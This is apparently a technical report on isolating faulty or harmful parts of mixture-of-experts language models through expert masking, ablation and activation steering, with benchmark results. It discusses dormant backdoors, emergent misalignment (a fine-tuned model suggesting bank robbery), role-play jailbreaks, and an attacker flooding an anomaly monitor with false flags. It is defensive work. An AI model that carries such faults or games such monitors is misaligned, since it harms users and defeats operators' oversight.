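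A different design might make anomalies easier to trace. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, all the experts in a layer add to the same list of numbers. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) instead gives each expert its own section of the list. In a task with known causes, this made the causes easier to locate, and removing one expert's section affected fewer of them. But the task was artificial, and an operator can't add this design to a model that has already been trained.

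### Why the anomaly rate would rise

Memory cells can deteriorate, so a rising error count is evidence of a worsening fault. But an expert's parameters don't change as long as the operator keeps loading the same model file, so a rising anomaly rate must have another cause.

| Cause | A useful check | Would isolating an expert help? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | Old test prompts still give normal results | Only if the new inputs expose a fault in that expert |
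| Changed parameters | The file's checksum differs from the approved version | Perhaps, but restoring the old file is usually better |
| Hardware or serving fault | The rate is higher on some machines or software versions | No, the operator should repair or remove the cause |
| Attack | Flagged requests share accounts or unusual wording | Sometimes, but blocking the requests may be enough |

A model can contain a dormant fault, such as a backdoor, from the day it enters service. Like a stuck memory cell, the fault has no effect until the right inputs arrive. The anomaly rate then rises as more of those inputs arrive, and isolation could work if the fault is confined to a few experts. But the rate can also rise because more people ask about a difficult subject, and isolating the experts that handle that subject would probably make the answers worse.

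A hardware fault can look like a fault in the model. Large models often spread their experts over many chips. If one chip silently computes wrong answers, the experts on it will have a high anomaly rate even though their parameters are fine. Masking these experts would stop the errors, but so would moving them to a healthy chip, which would not reduce the model's capability. Comparing the same expert on different machines would show whether the fault is in the chip or the parameters.

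An attacker could also exploit the counter by learning which prompts use a particular expert and sending many that trigger false flags, until the operator takes that healthy expert out of service.

### Degraded answers with a cause outside the model

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received noticeably worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

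The first bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. From 5 August, it affected about 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the error more common, and it affected 16 per cent of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A monitor that recognised the bad answers would have recorded a twentyfold increase, much like the burst of errors from a failing page. But masking an expert could not have corrected the bug, because the cause was the choice of server.

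The second bug, a configuration error on one type of chip, occasionally gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. It sometimes made the server drop the most probable token when selecting the next one from the model's list of probabilities. The model had already finished its calculation for that token, so a probe on its internal activity would have found nothing wrong at that point.

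Anthropic's usual tests missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The compiler bug was particularly hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work one time and fail the next. So although replaying old prompts is a useful check, one normal result doesn't rule out a serving fault.

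Anthropic had a similar experience in spring 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes complaints about the company's coding tool to three changes in the surrounding product. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, another had a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and the third added an instruction to keep answers short. The systems that run the model were working normally.

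These cases suggest that an operator should record the server, software version and product settings with every flag, as well as the experts involved. In August 2025, such records could have shown that bad answers to short requests came disproportionately from the long-text servers. But they would have helped only if a monitor had first detected the lower quality, which Anthropic's evaluations failed to do.

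## Taking experts out of a running model

If an operator has traced a series of flagged outputs to one expert and ruled out a faulty chip or server, the simplest way to quarantine that expert is to mask it so that the router can't select it. The expert's parameters stay in memory unchanged, so the operator can end the quarantine by removing the mask.

### What the router does without one expert

For each token, the router gives every expert i in the layer a score zᵢ. Many models turn the scores into probabilities:

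pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_N))

where N is the number of experts in the layer. The router picks the k experts with the highest probabilities. In many models, each of them then gets the weight

gᵢ = pᵢ / (sum of the k chosen probabilities)

so the weights add up to 1. A masked expert has a score of minus infinity, which gives it a probability of 0.

Take a layer with four experts, of which the router picks two.

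| Expert | Score | Probability | Weight | Weight with A masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 1.79 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Normally the router picks A and B. With A masked, it picks B and the next-best expert, C. Their original probabilities add up to 0.5, so B's weight is 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.6 and C's is 0.20 / 0.5 = 0.4.

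An expert actually outputs thousands of numbers, but one is enough to show the effect. If A produces 10, B produces 5 and C produces 2, the layer's result is normally 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. With A masked, it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8. If C had learned almost the same thing as A and produced 9, the result would be 6.6. The damage therefore depends on A's original weight and on how closely C resembles A.

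The router would not have picked A for most tokens anyway. With an even load in DeepSeek V3, masking an expert makes no difference to 31 out of 32 tokens in that layer. Even an expert that the router does pick may contribute little. *HDA-MoE* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a few of the chosen experts usually have most of the weight. Replacing a lower-ranked chosen expert with one that had narrowly missed selection barely changed the layer's output.

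But an expert that ranks eighth for one token may rank first for another, so a small average effect can include a few severe ones. For example, when Engmann and colleagues removed seven of a token's eight experts in the last layer of OLMoE, they measured an average loss of 35 per cent, but the probability of the correct next token fell by less than 2 per cent at the median position. At the worst-affected 5 per cent of positions, it fell to about a fourteenth of its former value or less. They removed the experts without replacing them, so masking might do less harm.

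### Keeping the weights on the right scale

Masking is one of several ways to disable an expert. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods by using each to disable the same experts, the least active half of those in a model. It measures perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The second column applies each method to the example above.

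| Method | Weights with A disabled | Qwen3-30B | Granite 3B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts disabled | A 0.6, B 0.4 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Masking | B 0.6, C 0.4 | 10.9 | 44.3 | 45.2 |
| Leave A's place empty | B 0.4 | 11.2 | 112.6 | 17.2 |
| Leave it empty and rescale the rest | B 1.0 | 11.5 | 74.0 | 258,622 |
| Replace A but keep the original probabilities | B 0.30, C 0.20 | 111.8 | 10,302 | 16.6 |

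Which method is worst depends on how the model was trained to weight its experts. Qwen3 and Granite divide the chosen probabilities by their sum, as in the example. If the operator's code skips that division, every expert's contribution becomes too small. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an older and much smaller relative of DeepSeek V3, uses the probabilities as they are, so its weights add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 makes the experts' contributions too large in each of its 26 expert layers. DeepSeek V3 divides by the sum, as Qwen3 does.

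Using the wrong weighting rule can do more harm than removing experts. Cheng and colleagues also ran OLMoE with every expert available and 16 active for each token instead of the usual 8. Perplexity was 10.75 with the model's own rule and 88.76 when they rescaled the weights. Rescaling by mistake would therefore affect even tokens that would not have been routed to the quarantined expert.

Masking did better than both alternatives on OLMoE, but on DeepSeek-V2-Lite it gave a higher perplexity than leaving the places empty. The slightly larger weights after masking seem to have caused that increase, because the method in the last row ranks the experts in the same order and differs only in keeping the original probabilities. These differences would probably be much smaller with one expert disabled instead of half of them, but an operator should still test the method on the actual model before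 needing it.

### Masking experts lost to a failed chip

The closest practice to expert quarantine comes from hardware repair. Operators spread DeepSeek V3's experts over dozens of chips, so the failure of one chip can stop the whole service. ReviveMoE, a recovery system Li and colleagues built for Huawei's cloud, is designed to keep the service running without the failed chip. It can handle the experts on that chip in three ways.

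| Option | How it works | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Spare copies | Tokens go to copies of the experts on other chips | about 10 s |
| Role switch | A chip that was running attention loads the lost experts from disk | about 53 s |
| Missing experts | The router masks the lost experts | about 10 s |
| For comparison, a full restart | The system starts all its programs and reloads the model | 83.1 s |

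Operators already keep spare copies of busy experts to share the load, but a rarely used expert may have none. An attention chip can switch roles because every attention chip holds the same attention parameters, so the service can run with one fewer. Li and colleagues suggest combining two of the options by masking the lost experts immediately and loading them onto another chip in the background.

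The fastest recovery took 10.2 seconds on a system of 80 chips. Updating the router took less than 50 milliseconds of that. The system spent most of the rest reconnecting the remaining chips and preparing the model's program to run on one fewer chip. An operator who masks an expert on healthy hardware can skip those steps, so quarantine should take effect almost immediately.

The mask doesn't undo what the expert has already contributed. A language model stores some of its calculations for earlier tokens and reuses them for each new one, so in a conversation already under way, the stored numbers still reflect the expert's output. When a chip fails and the system loses a conversation's stored numbers, ReviveMoE sends the text so far to another chip, which recalculates them. After masking a suspect expert, an operator could do the same for every open conversation, although any text the expert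 had already influenced would remain.

### What the average score hides

Li and colleagues masked a growing share of DeepSeek V3's experts to test how many the model can lose. In one series, they masked the experts the model used most on each test. In another, they masked experts at regular intervals, such as every eighth one. The first three columns of scores are from the series with the most-used experts.

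| Share masked | Average of ten scores | MMLU | GSM8K | GSM8K, regular intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 0.845 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| 1/32 | 0.681 | 0.835 | 0.650 | 0.635 |
| 1/8 | 0.663 | 0.803 | 0.540 | 0.589 |
| 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.760 | 0.318 | 0.534 |
| 1/2 | 0.542 | 0.584 | 0.111 | 0.523 |

Losing 1/32 of the experts, or 8 in each of 58 layers (464 in total), hardly changed the average score. Quarantining one or two experts would remove far fewer. The small rise on GSM8K is probably due to chance.

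At 1/8, the average fell only slightly, from 0.683 to 0.663. But the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.641 to 0.540, which accounts for half of the total loss across the ten scores. At 1/4, the GSM8K score was 0.318, less than half its original value, while the average was still 0.625.

GSM8K is the only one of the ten tests that requires the model to write out a solution. The others are multiple-choice, so a damaged model needs only to rank the right answer above a few wrong ones, and can score 25 or 50 per cent by guessing. A written solution takes many steps, and one mistake can spoil it. Most people use language models to write, so GSM8K is probably the better guide to what users would notice.

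The average of 0.663 also doesn't describe any single version of the model, because the researchers chose a different set of experts for each test. A real quarantine applies one mask to all users. If the masked experts mostly handle mathematics, the loss on other subjects should be smaller than in these tests.

Masking the most-used experts in each layer separately would probably do more damage than the test Li and colleagues describe as a worst case. They added up how often each expert number was used across all the layers, then masked the most-used numbers in every layer. Expert 17 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 17 in another, so a busy expert in one layer could be left unmasked because the experts with the same number in other layers were rarely used.

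### Restoring the missing experts

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference*, reject running without the lost experts. In their view, once an expert is unreachable, later requests "are no longer executing the intended model". Their system, EEP, resumes service only when every expert is available on at least one working chip.

EEP looks for each lost expert in the fastest place first. If a working GPU already holds a copy where the new arrangement needs it, EEP only updates its records. Otherwise, it fetches a copy from another GPU. If no GPU has one, it loads a backup from the host machines' ordinary memory. For DeepSeek V3, the backups take about 670 GB across four machines.

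When the researchers shut down the process on one GPU, the service paused for 11 seconds and then continued with all its experts but less computing power. The failed process restarted separately and rejoined after another pause. Sun and colleagues give this pause as 8 seconds, although their throughput trace for a single GPU shows 4. A full restart took 348 seconds. In normal operation, the system's speed stayed within 4.4 per cent of a conventional system's.

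These times aren't directly comparable with Huawei's because the hardware and software were different. Still, EEP restored the complete model in about the time ReviveMoE took to resume without some experts. An operator with enough memory for the backups seems to have little reason to accept missing experts after a chip fails.

Moving tokens to a spare copy of an expert fixes a hardware fault but not a harmful behaviour learned in training, because the copy has the same weights and reproduces the behaviour.

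| Cause of the bad output | Use a spare copy | Reload from disk | Mask the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective chip | Works | Works, on another chip | Works, but the model loses some ability |
| Parameters corrupted in memory | Works if the copy is intact | Works | Works, but the model loses some ability |
| Fault learned in training | The copy has the same fault | The file has the same fault | Works if the fault is confined to that expert |

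A recovery system like EEP could undo a quarantine. If the operator deleted the suspect expert from the GPUs, EEP would treat it as lost and restore it from the backup. Masking the expert in the router avoids this. It also blocks every copy at once, because the router chooses the expert before the system decides which copy to use.

Sun and colleagues' objection still matters when restoring the expert would not solve the problem. The developer tested the complete model, and those results may not hold when an expert is missing. Refusal behaviour may depend on only a few experts, so isolating one can weaken a model's safeguards as well as its abilities. The most practical answer is to mask each group of experts likely to need isolating in a test copy beforehand, and repeat the developer's tests on that copy. With 14,848 routed experts, nobody can test every combination, but an operator could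 at least run the tests with the suspected group masked before masking it for all users.

### Experts that a model can't do without

Retiring one memory page costs the machine 4 KB whichever page it is. Experts differ much more. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found a handful whose removal ruins the whole model. There were 3 among the 6,144 experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 10 in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same design as DeepSeek V3. (They give R1's total as 15,677, apparently by counting 257 experts in all 61 layers, although the first three layers have none.)

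| Model and test | All experts | Without the super experts | Without as many random experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, average of nine standard tests | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B in reasoning mode, MATH-500 | 88.0 | 1.4 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 97.6 | 4.0 | 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, average of five difficult tests | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

The last column is encouraging for quarantine, since R1 lost almost no performance when the researchers removed ten experts at random. But without its super experts, Qwen3 repeated itself until it reached the length limit on nearly every problem in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

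Super experts matter because they help keep attention on the first token of a text. An attention head has to direct its attention somewhere, even when no earlier token is relevant, and it often directs most of it to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The router sends this token to the super experts, which give it some extremely large values, and later heads respond to those values. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts from Qwen3, attention to the first token fell by about 90 per cent across the layers, so every later token received the wrong mixture of information.

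A monitor that compared each expert with its peers, as AEGIS does with GPUs, would flag the three super experts in Qwen3 as faulty, even though they are the ones the model depends on most. The largest values they produced were 744, 540 and 430, while the next expert reached only 63.5. Comparing each expert with its own past activity would avoid this mistake.

It is unclear how this fits with the ReviveMoE results. DeepSeek V3 and R1 come from the same base model, and Su and colleagues found that further training left the super experts unchanged in the models they checked, so V3 should have about the same ten. Masking every second expert would almost certainly disable some of them if they were ordinary routed experts, yet V3's average fell only from 0.683 to 0.631. This may be because Su and colleagues skipped the super experts without replacing them, whereas ReviveMoE's router picked the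 next-best experts. Alternatively, some of the ten may be shared experts, which a router mask doesn't affect. Masking R1's super experts and letting the router replace them would help settle the question.

Until then, the safe policy is to exempt super experts from automatic quarantine. The same experts appeared in tests on general, mathematical, Chinese and program code text, so an operator can identify them before the model enters service, using a tool that Su and colleagues provide. Linux has a similar exception, since it can't soft-offline most of the memory that holds the kernel's own data. If a super expert had a learned fault, the operator would have to return to an earlier version of the model or take the model out of service.

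### Why a rarely used expert can still matter

An operator might expect that quarantining an expert with little traffic would be harmless. Research on pruning, which permanently deletes experts to save memory, shows that this can be badly wrong. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score each expert by

S = average of (weight × size of the expert's output)

taken only over the tokens for which the router picks it. For the token in the four-expert example, A contributes 0.6 × 10 = 6 and B contributes 0.4 × 5 = 2. A specialist that the router picks once in 10,000 tokens can still have a high score, because the tokens that don't use it don't count.

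The researchers then deleted half of the experts in Kimi-K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, and compared using this score to choose which experts to delete with deleting the least-used ones.

| Experts deleted from Kimi-K2 | Coding | Multiple choice | Tool use over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.631 | 0.780 | 0.355 |
| The half with the lowest scores | 0.624 | 0.643 | 0.164 |
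| The least-used half | 0.056 | 0.439 | 0.003 |

Deleting the least-used experts almost destroyed the model's ability to write programs, while deleting the same number by score hardly affected it. The choice of experts also made a large difference when Cheng and colleagues disabled half of those in Granite 3B and left their places empty. Perplexity was 113 when they disabled the least active experts and between 11,428 and 93,759 for three random choices. Some of the random sets may have included the equivalent of super experts, though Cheng and colleagues didn't check.

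The version of Kimi-K2 that kept almost all of its coding ability lost more than half of its score for using tools over several turns. In other models, when Lasby and colleagues scored the experts on general web text instead of programming examples, coding accuracy collapsed, in some cases to zero. An expert that looks dispensable on one kind of text may therefore be essential for another.

Quarantining an expert may harm a model more than the best pruning results suggest. Lasby and colleagues could delete the experts whose removal would do the least damage, but an operator has to isolate the suspect expert, which may be one of the most useful in the model. The score can give a rough idea of the damage beforehand. If a suspect expert scores low on every kind of text that users send, masking it is a small risk. If it scores high, the operator should compare the expected drop in performance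 with the harm that the expert is causing, and consider blocking the affected requests instead.

### Models built to lose experts

Some researchers have designed models so that operators can remove experts cleanly. In Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), *FlexOlmo*, the aim was to let organisations contribute to a model without sharing their data, and withdraw later if they wish. Training has three stages:

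1. The developers train an ordinary model on public text.
2. Each organisation adds one expert and trains it on its own data. The public model's parameters stay fixed, so everything the model learns from that data goes into the new expert and its row in the router.
3. The developers combine all the experts and router rows in one model. They can also adjust the router briefly, using public text that resembles the private data.

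Deleting an expert and its row removes it from the model. Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news from the largest version, which had a public expert and seven others. The model became worse at writing news articles, but its performance on other tasks changed little.

This design would make quarantine much easier because each expert has a known source. If one organisation's data contained a backdoor, the fault would be in that organisation's expert, and the operator would not have to search 14,848 candidates for it. In an ordinary model, all the experts learn from the same data at the same time, so the operator could not assume that the fault was confined to one known expert.

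The experts are also much larger. FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion when four of its eight experts are active, so each expert has about 4 billion. That is nearly a hundred times as many as in DeepSeek V3. Removing one discards everything the model learned from a whole dataset. In a smaller comparison with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 on a set of tests, below the 51.5 of a conventional model trained on the same data with twice as much computation, but above the 46.3 of one trained with equal computation.

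*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) produces smaller separable groups of experts without assigning data to experts in advance. During training, the router chooses a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. Documents on similar subjects tend to use similar pools, so the experts come to specialise in subjects such as mathematics or health. In a conventional model trained for comparison, the experts specialised more in details such as prepositions and punctuation.

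For each subject, the researchers then kept only the most relevant quarter of the experts. EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the conventional model about 10. With an eighth of the experts, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. With all its experts, EMO performed about as well as the conventional model, although it scored slightly lower on GSM8K (12.0 against 13.9). Both models have only 14 billion parameters, so the method has not yet been shown to work at the scale of DeepSeek V3.

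EMO's results suggest that a model can keep its ability in a subject after losing experts outside that subject's group. Quarantine also requires that removing a group removes the unwanted behaviour. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tests this by moving hazardous knowledge into a set of added experts that an operator can delete. In a version of Qwen3.5, deleting the experts for biology lowered the score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, from 80.8 to 32.4 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 80.1 to 77.2.

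The separation weakened when the researchers trained the model further. When they deleted the same experts afterwards, the model scored 42.8 per cent on WMDP, so some of the knowledge had probably returned to the rest of the model. An operator who relies on removable experts would have to repeat the test after each round of training. The method also works only for harms that the developer anticipated, because a fault nobody knew about during training could still be anywhere in the model.

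## Switching off circuits, features and attention heads

A router mask can't disable the shared experts or the attention heads, and it can't separate an expert's harmful behaviour from its useful work. To isolate anything smaller than an expert, an operator has to change the model's internal activity as it runs.

### Ways to silence a part

An operator switches off an attention head by replacing its output with values that don't depend on the current text. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output, and resample ablation uses its output on an unrelated text.

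A head can be switched off by setting its output to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model. If a head's output is normally close to 5, later layers learned in training to work with values near 5, and a sudden 0 can disturb them even if the head was doing nothing useful. Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the output with its average. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this deletes only the information that varies between texts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the constant that does the least damage.

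However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in small image-recognition networks, setting activations to zero did significantly less damage than replacing them with their mean. An operator would have to test both methods on the actual model.

Silencing a feature means removing the activity along its direction. If h is the token's list and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, then projecting out the direction gives

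h′ = h − (h·v)v

For example, if h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the activity along v is h·v = 2. Subtracting 2v leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no activity along v. The subtraction doesn't change anything at right angles to v.

Capping is milder, because it acts only when the activity leaves its normal range. With an upper limit c, the rule is

h′ = h − max(h·v − c, 0)v

If c is 3, the list in the example doesn't change. If c is 1.5, the activity along v falls from 2 to 1.5.

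Suppose that the activity along some direction is usually between 4 and 6, with an average of 5.

| Method | Ordinary text, activity 4.5 | Suspicious text, activity 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting out | 0 | 0 |
| Replacing with the mean | 5 | 5 |
| Capping at 6 | 4.5 | 6 |

Only capping leaves ordinary text unaffected. But the capped part stays in service, so capping can't stop a fault that operates within the normal range.

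### Why the parts overlap

Features overlap, so they lack the exact boundaries of a page of memory, which has a definite first and last byte. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example with three colours and two neurons, the units whose activity makes up a model's lists of numbers.

| Colour | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | After zeroing neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
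| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | (−0.5, 0) |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | (−0.5, 0) |

Neither neuron represents only one colour. Zeroing neuron 2 to remove green leaves red intact but makes green and blue identical. Projecting out the green direction works better because it removes green completely and leaves red and blue distinguishable, although each loses 13 per cent of its strength.

The loss depends on how much the directions overlap. If the cosine of the angle between two features is c, projecting out one leaves the other with √(1 − c²) of its strength. Here c is −0.5, which gives 0.87. Most pairs of unrelated directions in a list of several thousand numbers are nearly at right angles, and a cosine of 0.1 reduces the strength by only half a per cent. Closely related features probably overlap more, and the losses add up if the operator projects out many directions.

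Neurons in real models can correspond even less closely to any single concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one that might respond to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that such features don't necessarily overlap, because they may be at right angles to one another without lining up with the neurons. In that case, zeroing the neuron would damage several features, while projecting out one feature would leave the others intact. A direction is usually a better target than a neuron, whether or not the features overlap.

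Attention heads have clear boundaries, but one head can serve several tasks. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves this for a simplified model in which a feature helps task B but interferes with task A. Both tasks start with about the same error. If the feature sits in a head of its own, deleting that head removes nearly all the error on A but roughly quadruples the error on B. Even though the deletion targets exactly the right head, it harms B three times as much as it helps A.

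### Suppressing a harmful persona

The best-studied example of a harmful feature comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can become malicious on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank.

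The researchers looked for the features responsible with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case one of 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad fine-tuning, then tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to every token:

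h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Ten features strongly affected misalignment both when strengthened and when suppressed. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters.

Unlike projecting out, steering shifts every token by the same amount, however active the feature was. Too large a shift makes the model incoherent, so Wang and colleagues limited the strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10 per cent. That rate is acceptable in an experiment but far too high for a public service, which would need weaker steering.

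Suppressing one feature may also leave part of the problem in place. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. None of the misaligned models behaved exactly as if a single feature were responsible.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from three of the models after fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical advice.

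| Model | Before steering | After steering one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 1.3% |

These reductions are large, but the test had only eight questions, each answered 30 times, and another language model judged the answers. The researchers achieved these results by strengthening a feature that the bad fine-tuning had weakened, such as one for polite uncertainty in Gemma. Suppressing a harmful feature sometimes worked about as well. In Gemma 2, suppressing a feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced misalignment to about 1 per cent.

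Suppressing the features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it. An operator therefore can't choose what to isolate just by switching features on and seeing which produce the bad behaviour. The operator also has to test suppressing them, on more than one subject, because models fine-tuned on subtly harmful answers about security were harder to correct than those fine-tuned on medical advice.

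These features have other uses. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that the directions involved exist before the bad fine-tuning, so suppressing them removes something the original model had. For instance, a model without its toxic persona might write less convincing villains.

When fine-tuning is known to have caused the misalignment, retraining may be a better remedy than suppression. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on correct code for 35 steps, after which only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Suppression is useful as a temporary measure, since the operator can apply it immediately and remove it at any time.

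### Keeping a model in its usual role

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested capping on a broader direction. They had models play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and subtracted the average activity in those roles from the activity in the model's usual role as an assistant. The difference gives a direction called the assistant axis, and a low value along it means the model has drifted from its usual role. Models tended to drift when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to talk about their own nature. Harmful answers were more common after drift, though some other roles were harmless.

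The cap here is a minimum. If the activity falls below this minimum, the system raises the activity to meet it, and otherwise does nothing. Lu and colleagues recorded 912,000 responses and set the minimum at the 25th percentile. They applied it in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

Capping reduced harmful answers to prompts that use role-play to get around a model's safeguards by nearly 60 per cent. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. This is one of the most encouraging results for isolating part of a model, but it is probably a little optimistic because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and limits and reported the best.

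The result also depends on what counts as normal. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured the same axis in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. With the limit set on English text, the model's ordinary state fell below it in every language except English. Enforcing the limit would therefore have altered normal answers, most of all in languages with little text on the web. An anomaly counter using this limit would raise a false alarm on nearly every conversation that wasn't in English.

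The direction carried over between languages better than the limit did. Yoo and colleagues gave the model harmful requests in nine languages and steered it along the English axis and along each language's own axis. When they steered away from the assistant role, the rate of harmful answers differed by only about 2 percentage points between the two axes. An operator might therefore be able to use one direction for all languages but would need a separate limit for each.

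### The cost to ordinary tasks

Steering one feature rarely changes only one behaviour. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) found that simple statistics about a feature can partly predict the side effects of steering it. The useful statistics differ from model to model, so an operator can't rely on a rule from one model to predict side effects in another.

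How often the operator intervenes can matter as much as the choice of feature. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), the researchers tested an existing method at its best settings. When they steered every token, performance on MMLU collapsed, and the model produced fragments of web addresses instead of answers. Steering only the last token of the prompt avoided this. But the every-token result is more relevant to quarantine, which has to work for the whole answer.

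Better-chosen features do less harm. *CorrSteer* (2025) steered a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to improve its MMLU score. Steering corrected 697 answers and made 182 correct answers wrong. Fine-tuning achieved about the same net gain, but corrected 1,616 and made 1,108 wrong. Steering was clearly more precise, although about one in five of the answers it changed still became worse. The aim was also to raise the score, not to suppress anything.

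Projecting out a direction can also have side effects that seem unrelated to its purpose. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) measured generally lower scores on harmless reasoning tests after removing one direction, and *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found that a similar change made models more optimistic and wordier in justifying their decisions. Standard ability tests would not detect the added optimism and wordiness.

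### Why the behaviour can survive

When researchers remove part of a model, later parts often make up for some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) named this after the monster that grew new heads. Knocking out one attention layer in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, increased the effect of another. This happened even though Chinchilla was trained without dropout, which some researchers had suspected was the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so the network learns to work without them.

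*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair by comparing how much a head directly adds to the correct word's score with how much the score falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the apparent repair after a part is removed is the loss of opposition from other parts, and that nothing switches on to fix the damage. Those parts oppose the removed part all the time, and their opposition disappears along with the signal that caused it. Suppose a neuron pushes an answer up by 10 and a counterweight in a later layer pushes it down by 3, for a total of 7. Removing the neuron also stops the counterweight's push, so the total falls to 0. The loss is 7 instead of 10, so it looks as if something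 had repaired the other 3.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. One or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict in each model. The researchers weakened that signal by degrees and measured the response of later parts:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). E is the later part's contribution to the verdict, "own" is its contribution without the signal, and γ is a constant. If γ is negative, the part is a counterweight. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded in this way, and 52 of those were counterweights. A part that switched on only after damage would have produced a bend in the line.

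The parameters alone roughly predicted which parts would respond most, with a rank correlation of 0.73. An operator could use this to estimate in advance how much of a behaviour would survive. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers selected parts linked to words for truth and falsehood.

The compensation for a removed part comes from specific other parts of the model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for the backups of a set of three attention heads by removing the set and then testing other heads. The method ranked true backups above other heads about 94 per cent of the time. When it removed other sets of three whose loss did equal damage, the figure was 40 per cent, worse than guessing. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) came to a similar conclusion for an image model.

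*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that when an early layer was removed from one model for tabular data, the final result typically did not recover.

When quarantine takes a useful part out of service, self-repair reduces the loss. But it can preserve harmful behaviour just as well, because the same compensation applies to any output. In the example with the head, isolating a part responsible for 0.5 of a harmful output would reduce that output by only 0.2.

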